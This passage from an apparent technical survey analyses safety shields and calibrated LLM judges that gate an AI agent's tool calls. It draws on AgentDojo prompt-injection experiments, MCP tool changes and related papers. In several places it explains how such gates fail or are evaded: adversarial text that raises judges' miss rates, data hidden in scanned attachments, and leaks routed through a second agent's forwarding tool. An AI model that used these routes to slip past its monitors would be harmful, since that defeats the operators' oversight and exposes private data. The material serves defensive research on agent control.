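### The best possible trade-off

Lowering the threshold reduces misses but causes more false alarms. Suppose a judge rates emails as low, medium or high risk, with these frequencies:

| Rating | Share of violating emails | Share of compliant emails |
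|---|---|---|
| low | 2% | 60% |
| medium | 18% | 30% |
| high | 80% | 10% |

Blocking only the "high" emails gives a miss rate of 20 percent and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. Blocking the "medium" emails as well changes these rates to 2 and 40 percent. To get a miss rate of exactly 5 percent, the gate can block all "high" emails and a random five-sixths of the "medium" ones, which gives a false-alarm rate of 35 percent.

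No other use of these ratings does better. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best rule first blocks the actions whose ratings have the highest likelihood ratio, which is a rating's frequency among violations divided by its frequency among compliant actions. Here the ratio is 8 for "high" and 0.6 for "medium". Ray applies the lemma to gates and concludes that no ensemble or wrapper can beat this rule with the same information.

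More information, such as the conversation before the email, can only improve the best possible rule, but a particular judge may still use it badly. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of identical tool calls. In each pair, the instruction for one call came from the user and the instruction for the other came from an untrusted tool output. A judge that saw only the calls could not tell them apart. When the source was visible, a 7-billion-parameter model gave the unauthorized call a higher score in 116 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter model did so in only 15 pairs and gave both calls the same score in the other 108. A 0.5-billion-parameter model gave both calls the same score in every pair.

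### Conformal calibration

In practice, nobody knows the frequencies in such a table. Conformal calibration sets the threshold from a sample of known violations without assuming anything about the shape of their score distribution. For a permitted miss rate τ, it works as follows:

1. Collect N violating actions and have the judge score them.
2. Compute k, the whole-number part of (N + 1)τ.
3. Use the k-th lowest score as the threshold, and block every action that reaches it.
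4. If k is 0, block everything.

The method assumes that the new violation is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every order of the N + 1 examples is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it falls below the k-th lowest old score with probability at most k/(N + 1), which is at most τ. Only the violations have to be exchangeable, so the guarantee still holds if violations become more frequent, but not if the kind of violation changes.

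For a session with up to H actions and a permitted risk of δ, Ray calibrates each action to δ/H. The chances of a miss then add up to at most δ, even if the errors depend on one another. With δ = 5 percent and H = 20, the permitted miss rate per action is 0.25 percent, and k stays at 0 until the company has 399 examples of violations.

Calibrating on whole sessions avoids the division by H. The method uses the lowest-scoring violation in each session, because a session is unsafe if the gate misses even one. For a target of 5 percent, 19 recorded sessions can be enough to get a threshold that permits some actions. However, this requires the stronger assumption that entire recorded sessions are exchangeable with those in deployment.

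### Twenty-three judges

Ray had 23 judges score 132 instructions from AgentDojo. The 97 ordinary user requests counted as compliant, and the 35 attack goals counted as violations. The judges were given only the instructions, with no tool calls or earlier conversation. Depending on the judge, a randomly chosen violation scored higher than a randomly chosen compliant request 66 to 86 percent of the time. Larger models were not consistently better, and no judge was significantly better than Gemma-2-9B, which reached 81 percent.

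Ray then repeatedly calibrated each judge on half of the items and tested it on the other half. With a target miss rate of 5 percent, all 23 gates blocked everything. Calibrating to that target takes at least 19 violations, but half of the 35 available is only 17 or 18, so even a perfect judge would have blocked everything.

With a target of 10 percent, Gemma-2-9B missed 1 percent of violations but blocked 78 percent of compliant requests. With a target of 20 percent, it missed 13.8 percent, although the true rate could be as high as 26 percent.

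Some judges did much better on other material. On a separate set of 60 tool calls, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with a 10 percent target missed 6.4 percent of violations and blocked only 3 percent of compliant calls. Llama Guard 3, a classifier built to detect harmful content, flagged 85 percent of the violations in this set but only 54 percent of the AgentDojo attack goals. A company therefore has to test a judge on violations of the company's own rule.

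### Blocking changes what the agent does next

A test on recorded actions doesn't show how the agent reacts to a blocked action. Ray proves that this can matter with an example of two systems, retold here as two office assistants. Each assistant proposes an email that may violate rule C, and the judge gives every email the same score. If the gate allows the email, both assistants do something harmless next. If the gate blocks it, the first assistant still does something harmless, but the second writes another email that may violate the rule.

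In tests without blocking, the two assistants produce identical records and scores. But to prevent every violation, the gate must block once per session for the first assistant and twice for the second. If half of the emails in question are compliant, the gate makes 0.5 unnecessary refusals per session for the first and 1.0 for the second. Nobody could detect this difference from the test records, however many there were.

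Ray also computed the best gates for a small model of an agent that retries once. The judge could not tell second proposals apart, but they were violations 60 percent of the time after a blocked high-scoring proposal and 2 percent of the time after a blocked low-scoring one. With a permitted risk of 5 percent, a gate that stored the first score blocked an average of 0.55 compliant proposals per session. A gate that used only the current score and the step blocked 0.86, and one with a fixed threshold blocked 1.14. When the labeler is fallible, the shield's state should therefore include refusals, because they are evidence about the next proposal. A shield with exact labels doesn't need to record them, since a refused call has no effect.

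To measure the effect of blocking directly, Ray reran a 7-billion-parameter agent on AgentDojo tasks under attack, with a judge scoring each call before it ran:

| Judge | Calls blocked | Successful attacks, of 949 episodes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The smaller judge stopped most attacks, but mainly because it blocked most calls. In the workspace tasks, no attack succeeded even without a gate. The smaller judge still blocked 85 percent of the calls there and reduced task completion from 26.4 to 16.3 percent. The larger judge interfered much less, but its overall effect on attacks was too small to distinguish from chance.

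These runs fixed the threshold at 0.5 for the smaller judge and 0.7 for the larger one, so the results do not show the best that either judge could do. Gemma-2-9B, one of the better judges on the recorded instructions, did no better in live runs. At its strictest setting, it blocked 35 percent of calls in the banking tasks, but successful attacks fell only from 12 to 9 of 144.

In a further rerun of 389 matched episodes, the gate with the smaller judge prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 5 attacks succeeded only with the gate. With the larger judge, the gate prevented 29 attacks, and 22 succeeded only with it. A refusal can change what the agent does next, and an attack that failed without the gate may then succeed.

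### Inputs chosen by an attacker

Conformal calibration also fails if an attacker can influence the text that the judge reads. The attacker can make a harmful action look less suspicious by changing only the text around it. The new violations are then not exchangeable with the calibration examples.

If such changes can raise the miss rate by at most η at any threshold, Ray bounds the risk over H actions by

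δ + Hη.

To bring the risk back to δ, the company can calibrate each action to δ/H − η instead of δ/H. This works only if η is smaller than δ/H. For a risk of 5 percent over 20 actions, δ/H is 0.25 percent, so if an attacker can raise the miss rate by a quarter of a percentage point, the gate has to block everything.

Ray's measured effects were far larger. Adding one fixed 16-token passage to the text raised the miss rate of 8 of 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points at a fixed threshold. The results for the other three were inconclusive. Such a test can show that the margin must be at least a certain size, but a guarantee needs an upper limit on the effect of any permitted change, which trying a few changes cannot establish. This kind of attack doesn't affect exact checks, such as the running totals for rule B, because they don't use the judge's score.

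### MENTOR's labeler

MENTOR's labeler has a narrower task, because it reads only the user's request and the free-text results of tools. Anand and colleagues restrict the labeler's output in two ways:

- Before the first tool call, it turns the request into one or more pseudo tool calls with a fixed format, such as request_travel(Toronto, Chicago, class=business, urgent=false). The specification includes an instruction for extracting each argument.
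- After a tool returns free text, it chooses exactly one label from a small vocabulary or no label at all. For example, it might label a distance report as "500 km or more".

A small label vocabulary limits what text planted in a tool result can achieve through the labeler, since the text may cause a wrong label but cannot add a new one. A wrong label can still lead the shield to allow a forbidden call. A sound shield would also have to treat a missing label as the most restrictive one.

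The choice of labeler mattered greatly in one domain and little in another. The table shows the share of tasks that a Qwen3 agent with the prompt shield solved in all three runs:

| Labeler | Sneaky Sasquatch | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 35% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 70% | 39% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 68% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 | 7% | 42% |
| Qwen3 | 5% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 | 2% | 44% |

Without a shield, the same agent solved 33 percent of the Sneaky Sasquatch tasks in all five runs, which is a stricter test. A shield with a poor labeler was therefore much worse than no shield. These figures measure task success, not how often each labeler missed a violation, so a labeler could score well and still make rare but dangerous mistakes.

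To get a cheap labeler, Anand and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to imitate GPT-4.1. They trained it on about 6,700 labels from earlier runs, 441 paraphrased examples and 3,133 examples from 48 invented domains. They kept paraphrased and invented-domain examples only when GPT-4.1 gave the expected label. They excluded each benchmark family from the training data when testing on it, so the labeler always faced unfamiliar vocabularies.

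Across four domains and four agents, the small labeler led to a higher success rate than GPT-4.1 in seven of the sixteen combinations, a lower rate in seven and the same rate in two. It did worse mainly on Sneaky Sasquatch, where the Gemma 4 agent's rate fell from 79 to 58 percent. GPT-4.1 cost at most 1.2 US cents per test case, so for many companies the main benefit of a small labeler would be that they could run it on their own machines. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that any such labeler makes the shield less predictable, and suggest studying deterministic replacements.

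### ShieldAgent and soft rules

MENTOR treats its rules as absolute once it has the labels. *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) instead gives each rule a weight, because a language model extracts the rules from policy documents and some may be wrong. Chen, Kang and Li argue that enforcing every rule absolutely would cause too many false alarms. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues) had also used probabilistic logic, to make shielding easier to combine with deep reinforcement learning.

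ShieldAgent has a finite set of predicates. When a web agent proposes an action, the system retrieves the rules for that kind of action and uses language models, content classifiers and searches of the history to decide whether each predicate is true. Program code then checks the rules. Finally, a Markov logic network, a model that combines logical rules with probabilities, compares taking the action with not taking it. The probability of each option is proportional to

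exp(sum of the weights of the rules it satisfies).

ShieldAgent permits the action if its probability minus the probability of not acting is at least ε, a threshold that the user sets.

With soft weights, one rule can override another. Suppose rule A has weight 2 and the service rule has weight 3. The assistant has read a private file, and an outside customer is waiting for an answer. Sending the email satisfies only the service rule, and not sending it satisfies only rule A. Sending therefore has a probability of about 73 percent, and not sending about 27 percent. With ε = 0, the system would permit the email, which breaks rule A, even if every label were correct.

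Chen and colleagues tested ShieldAgent on safe and unsafe runs from six web environments. ShieldAgent classified 90.4 percent of the runs correctly when the attack targeted the agent's memory, and 91.7 percent when it targeted the web page. On average, it wrongly flagged 4.8 percent of safe runs and identified 90.1 percent of the violated rules. Checking each sample took a little over 30 seconds.

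The improvement in live use was smaller than one might expect from these figures. The share of completed tasks that complied with the policies rose in every environment, for example from 22.8 to 50.7 percent on GitLab and from 67.9 to 80.5 percent on a map site. But between a fifth and a half of completed tasks still broke a policy. ShieldAgent gave the agent feedback at each step, so a correct warning may have helped only if the agent acted on it.

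### Shields for imperfect perception

Robots have a similar problem when a neural network estimates their position from camera images. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) had the network return a set of possible positions, calibrated to contain the true one with a chosen probability. Their shield permits an action only if it is acceptable in every position in the set. The letter send-unsure treats an email address of unknown status in the same way.

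In a test of the idea, a simulated airplane had to follow the center line of a taxiway. Higher coverage made the airplane leave the taxiway less often, but it also produced larger sets, which more often left the shield with no permitted action. At 95 percent coverage, the airplane completed its run more often than with a shield that used the network's best guess. At higher coverage, it usually did worse because it got stuck. A language agent that gets stuck can stop and ask a person, if the rules allow it to wait.

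The calibration images came from random positions, whereas a shielded airplane visits some positions more than others. This breaks the exchangeability assumption, so Scarbro and colleagues leave a guarantee for the complete system to future work. For perfect perception, they prove that if the shield tolerates a risk of λ at each step and always has a permitted action, the risk over n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)^n, so tolerated risks accumulate in the same way as misses.

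In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) avoid the problem with the changing mix of positions by estimating error rates separately for each true state. They put a confidence interval around each rate and track every probability distribution over the true states that fits the observations. They permit an action only if it is acceptable with at least the required probability under all of these distributions.

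For rule A, the method would replace the record "clean" with a range of probabilities that the assistant has read a private file. Suppose that one in ten files it opens is private, independently of the others, and that the labeler has a miss rate of 5 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. A file labeled "other" then has about a 0.56 percent chance of being private. If the company accepts a 5 percent chance that the session is exposed, the assistant may open nine such files before the shield blocks outside emails. If the data are consistent with a miss rate as high as 10 percent, it may open only four.

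Scarbro and Mangal's guarantee covers a limited number of steps and assumes exact knowledge of how the state changes. In the example, this includes the share of private files, which depends on what the assistant chooses to open. Their sound algorithm was also too slow for the largest of their four test systems. A faster, sampling-based version could handle larger models but lacks the same guarantee.

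Replacing the agent may also change a labeler's error rates more for text than for images. A camera at a given position records much the same scene whichever controller steered the robot there. But the letter "personal data to an outsider" covers many different emails, and a new language model may write kinds that the labeler misses more often. A company that replaces its agent would therefore need to measure the labeler's error rates again on the new agent's output, even if the rules and tools stayed the same.

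### When an average guarantee is enough

A sound shield permits no violation in any session its model covers, whereas a calibrated gate limits the risk on average, over both sessions and the calibration samples the company might have drawn. With a 5 percent target, 10,000 sessions could include about 500 violations without contradicting the guarantee, and an unlucky calibration sample could lead to more.

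An average miss rate can also hide a group of cases in which the judge always fails. Suppose 5 percent of violating emails contain the personal data in a scanned attachment, and the judge misses all of these but no others. Its miss rate is 5 percent, but anyone who discovers this weakness can leak data every time by sending it as a scan.

Labeling errors also undermine the shield's ability to look ahead. If the labeler misses a private read, the assistant can still reach the conflict between rule A and the service rule that the shield was meant to prevent, and a correct label at that point is too late to avoid it.

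An average guarantee can still be adequate when a single violation does limited harm, nobody is trying to cause one, and the calibration examples resemble the violations that occur with the gate in place. A rule against an impolite tone in customer emails might meet these conditions, but a rule against leaking medical records would not, because one leak can do serious and permanent harm.

Ray recommends exact checks wherever a program can evaluate the rule, and calibrated judges only for the rest. The office assistant would have exact gates for rules A and B and a judge for rule C. The judge is safest if it can only add refusals to those of a shield that tracks where data came from. It might then block a message with the actor's birthday, which the model remembers from training, and its misses could not weaken the shield's guarantee for labeled sources. If the company also lets the judge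 release messages that the shield would block, such as "We are closed on Monday" after the assistant has read the staff list, each miss can cause a leak.

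## Tool sets that change while the agent runs

A designer builds a shield's alphabet, contracts and labelers for a particular list of tools, but that list can change during a session. *MCP*, a thread on the Cursor code editor's user forum, describes servers that offer only a login tool at first and add others after the user logs in.

### How a change reaches the application

Under the Model Context Protocol, an application requests the list of tools from each server, and the server may change that list at any time. According to the change log in Model Context Protocol (2026), the list can no longer differ between connections since the July 2026 revision. It can still depend on the credentials sent with the request, so two agents in the same company may see different tools on one server. A tool call can also change the list. In a Python example by Model Context Protocol, calling `enable_reports`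 adds a second tool, `sprint_report`.

To learn of changes promptly, the application has to subscribe to them. Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026) describes how this works:

1. The application opens a stream with the request `subscriptions/listen` and sets `toolsListChanged` to true.
2. The server confirms which kinds of notice it will send, leaving out any that it does not support.
3. When the list changes, the server sends the notice `notifications/tools/list_changed`, which does not name the tool concerned.
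4. The application requests the list again.

The specification recommends the notice but does not require it, and a notice can get lost if the connection breaks. Servers also state how long an application may reuse a list, for example five minutes. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) calls this duration a hint, because the server may change its tools sooner. A shield therefore has to stay sound when its copy of the list is out of date.

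### Four changes around the office assistant

Suppose the mail server adds `forward_email(message, to)`. The shield for rule A has no letter for this tool. If the application refuses every call without a letter, the assistant can execute the same actions as before, so the old guarantee holds. If the application instead treats unknown tools as harmless, the assistant could read /private/salaries.csv and then forward a message to a client.

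Now suppose the server removes `send_email`. This does no harm under rule A alone, because the assistant can still read files or stop. But the service rule requires an outside email after a customer's question, and a customer may write at any time, so every state becomes losing. No shield exists until the company restores the tool or suspends the rule.

The server may also remove the tool just after the shield has permitted a call. The call then returns an "unknown tool" error, and the shield must not record the customer's question as answered. The shield should count a duty as fulfilled only when the tool's result confirms it.

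A tool that keeps its name but behaves differently is more dangerous. Suppose `transfer` pays in dollars until an update makes it pay in the recipient's currency. The call `transfer("bob", 100)` now sends Bob 100 pounds, which is worth more than 100 dollars and breaks rule B. The alphabet, states and winning region are unchanged, but the designer's assumption about the tool's effects is now false. The list of tools may not change either, because a tool definition in Model Context Protocol contains no version number or fingerprint of the code.

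The assistant's environment can change while its own tools stay the same. Suppose a second agent with different credentials gets `forward_email` and uses it to send reports from an internal mailbox to clients. The assistant reads the salary file and emails the figures to that mailbox. Its shield permits this as send-inside, and the second agent then forwards the figures to clients. Rule A holds as written, because the assistant emailed no outsider. But if the company wants the rule to cover the combined behavior of both agents, this is a violation. The assistant's shield could not account for it because its game has no move for the second agent's forwarding.

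The company could put both agents behind one shield with a shared state. Every call would then have to pass through the same checkpoint in a fixed order, and a private read by either agent would stop both from emailing clients. Alternatively, the assistant's shield could treat the internal mailbox as an outside address. This needs no coordination but also blocks harmless messages to the mailbox.

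### Admitting a new tool

Refusing unknown tools takes no computation, but it leaves every new tool unused until somebody has reviewed it. The application should also compare more than the tool's name, because a server could remove `send_email` and later offer a different tool under that name. Comparing the full definition catches some of these replacements. The server's name is not a reliable identifier, because the Model Context Protocol does not guarantee unique server names.

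If a reviewed contract establishes that `forward_email` delivers only to the address in `to`, the designer can give its calls the existing letters send-inside and send-outside. The game stays the same, so the only work is writing and reviewing the contract. The contract has to show that every possible outcome of the new calls fits the transitions of those letters.

Some tools fit no existing letter. For example, `send_file(path, to)` reads a file and emails it in one step. If the file is private and the recipient is an outsider, the call leads to "violated" from both "clean" and "exposed". None of rule A's letters leads from "clean" to "violated", so the designer needs a new one.

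When a letter is added, the shield can permit it in any state of the old winning region where all of the letter's outcomes stay in that region. This is sound because the old safe moves still exist, and it takes one check per state instead of solving the game again. For `send_file` with a private file and an outside recipient, the check fails in both states, so the shield always blocks the call.

The result may be stricter than necessary, because a new tool can make formerly losing states safe. Suppose the company adds `escalate(question)`, which passes a question to a colleague, and counts this as an answer under the service rule. The assistant can now read private files and still deal with any customer who writes in. But the old winning region excludes the exposed states, so the shield will forbid private reads until somebody recomputes the region.

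None of these measures detects a change in a tool's behavior if its definition stays the same. The company can prevent such changes by pinning the version, which means running its own copy of the reviewed code and updating it only after another review. Pinning delays security fixes and is impossible for servers available only remotely. A pinned `transfer` tool's behavior can still change if it relies on a bank's remote service.

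### Updating the shield after a removal

When a tool disappears, the old winning region remains correct if every state in it still has a move that stays inside the region. Otherwise, the application can add the states without such a move to the old losing set and continue the backward computation from there.

*Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (Anand, Nayak and Schmuck, 2023) presents a similar method for machines whose moving parts may fail. The method stores the solution as a template of forbidden and required moves. When moves become unavailable, the program checks whether the template still works, which takes time linear in the size of the game. It solves the game again only if the template no longer works.

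They tested this on more than 200 games from a synthesis competition. Even when 30 percent of the moves were missing, most games needed no new solution, and the conflicts in the others affected very few states. These results may not hold as well for tool lists, because the experiment removed moves at random, whereas losing a tool removes the same letter in every state.

The templates also saved time when new rules arrived one by one. In about 1,400 test games, the method took 91 milliseconds on average, compared with 208 for an established solver that started from scratch after each new rule. When all the rules were available at the start, the established solver was faster, averaging 47 milliseconds compared with 60 for the template method. In *Follow the STARs*, Anand and colleagues use such templates for a simulated factory robot, and a user can add walls and targets while the robot moves.

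### Dynamic shields

New tools often bring new rules, and a company may know in advance which rules could become necessary. Preparing a shield for every combination is rarely practical, because n rules have 2^n combinations. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, instead compute one shield per rule in advance. When they learn which rules apply, they combine the corresponding shields in two steps:

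1. In each state, keep only the actions that all these shields permit.
2. Delete every state with no action left, then every action that could lead to a deleted state, and repeat until nothing changes.

Rule A and the service rule need the second step because their shields allow no action in common when the assistant is exposed and a question is waiting. Deleting that state leads to the same ban on private reads as computing one shield for both rules.

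Corsi and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that sees only nearby obstacles. On the coarsest grid, the robot's field of view had 400 cells, each of which could contain an obstacle, so there were 2^400 possible arrangements of obstacles. Preparing the separate shields took about 3 minutes on this grid and 19 minutes on the finest. During the run, combining the shields took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on average, and was up to five times faster than computing a new shield.

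An office assistant can usually wait a few seconds for a shield update, though a robot may not be able to. The application can refuse a new tool until the update is done. For small games such as the one for rule A, even a full recomputation is almost instant, and reviewing the tool will probably take much longer. The incremental methods matter more for games with many states.

The same method could prepare for the removal of tools, because removing a tool amounts to adding a rule that the agent never uses it. The company could compute one shield for each tool that might disappear, provided the state records which tool the agent used last.

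A new shield may not cover the agent's current state. Suppose the company introduces the service rule after the assistant has read a private file. The new winning region excludes the exposed state, so the new shield cannot take over. Corsi and colleagues keep the old shield in use until the new one covers the current state. They prove that this is safe for their robot because the obstacles do not move and each shield treats everything beyond the robot's view as dangerous. The assistant, however, stays in the exposed state for the rest of the session, so the service rule would have to wait until the next session. Keeping the old shield may also fail after a tool is removed, because the old shield may rely on that tool.

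Other methods update the shield's model of the environment. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (2020) re-estimates the environment's behavior from observations and synthesizes a new shield at regular intervals. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) computes shields between decisions and can reuse earlier results. Observation might eventually reveal that `transfer` now pays in another currency, but only after the tool has sent too much money.

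### SPA's abstract tools

A plan that names no real tool could survive some changes to the list. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, test such plans with an agent that keeps results from one request to the next. Their aim is to protect the planner from malicious tool descriptions and planted instructions. In the system's abstract mode, it handles a request as follows:

1. A language model invents the tools that the request seems to need, with input and output schemas, without seeing the installed tools.
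2. A planner writes a complete plan that uses these abstract tools.
3. For each abstract tool, a mapper selects at most three installed tools with similar meanings and has a model write code that converts the inputs and outputs.
4. SPA checks the resulting plan against confidentiality and trust policies for the real tools. If a match or a check fails, nothing runs.

The request "Send Carol the sales report" might produce the abstract tool `deliver_report(person, report)`, which the mapper could match to `send_email` or to whatever mail tool later replaces it.

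Because the model invents new tools for each request, they do not form a fixed alphabet. A company could choose a fixed set of abstract tools instead and compute a shield over them. Suppose the mapper matches abstract tool u to real tool f, and the code g converts the inputs. The shield's proof then needs three facts about the match:

- Effects: E(f(g(x))) ⊆ D(u(x)) for every input x that the shield permits, so the real call does nothing beyond what the designer attributed to the abstract one.
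- Results: the converted output correctly reports what happened. If a failed email came back as a success, the shield would wrongly record a customer's question as answered.
- Availability: wherever the game relies on u, the application can make a suitable real call.

Similar meanings don't establish any of these facts. SPA also checks inputs and outputs against the schemas, but this catches only errors of form. Conversion code that swapped the sender's and recipient's account numbers would pass this check if both were strings.

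SPA checks information flow after matching, using policies for the real tools, so its security does not depend on the match. This requires the company to write those policies correctly and connect each tool name to the right code. A shield can likewise label the real call after conversion, just before it runs. It then needs no proof about the match for rules that only prohibit actions and that the environment cannot break by itself. A shield that plans ahead over abstract tools still needs that proof.

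Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo with the small model GPT-5.4 nano:

| Tools in the plan | Flow checks | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| real | off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| real | on | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| abstract | off | 14.1% | 0.0% |
| abstract | on | 6.7% | 0.0% |

About three quarters of the runs with abstract tools ended because the mapper found no valid match. Most of the plans never ran, so the absence of successful attacks in those rows is weak evidence that abstract tools prevent attacks.

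### Changes that void the log-based certificate

The assumptions behind Baheri and Wei's risk bound, from *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates*, have these consequences when the tool set changes:

| Change | Does the old bound hold? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| new tool that the shield refuses | yes | no agent behind the shield can use it |
| new tool added to an existing call type | not in general | its results may have different probabilities |
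| removed tool, with HALT still available | yes | having fewer actions cannot raise the worst-case risk |
| tool with changed behavior or permissions | no | the logs describe the old tool |
| second agent that can affect the recorded facts | no | the environment has changed |

The second row is stricter than the condition for a logical shield, because the bound also depends on how likely each outcome is.

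The designer can instead make the new tool a separate call type and rerun the calculation. The old logs remain usable if the new tool does not affect the results of other calls. Since the logs contain no observations of the new tool, the shield can permit it only where the risk stays within the budget even under the most harmful of the tool's listed results.
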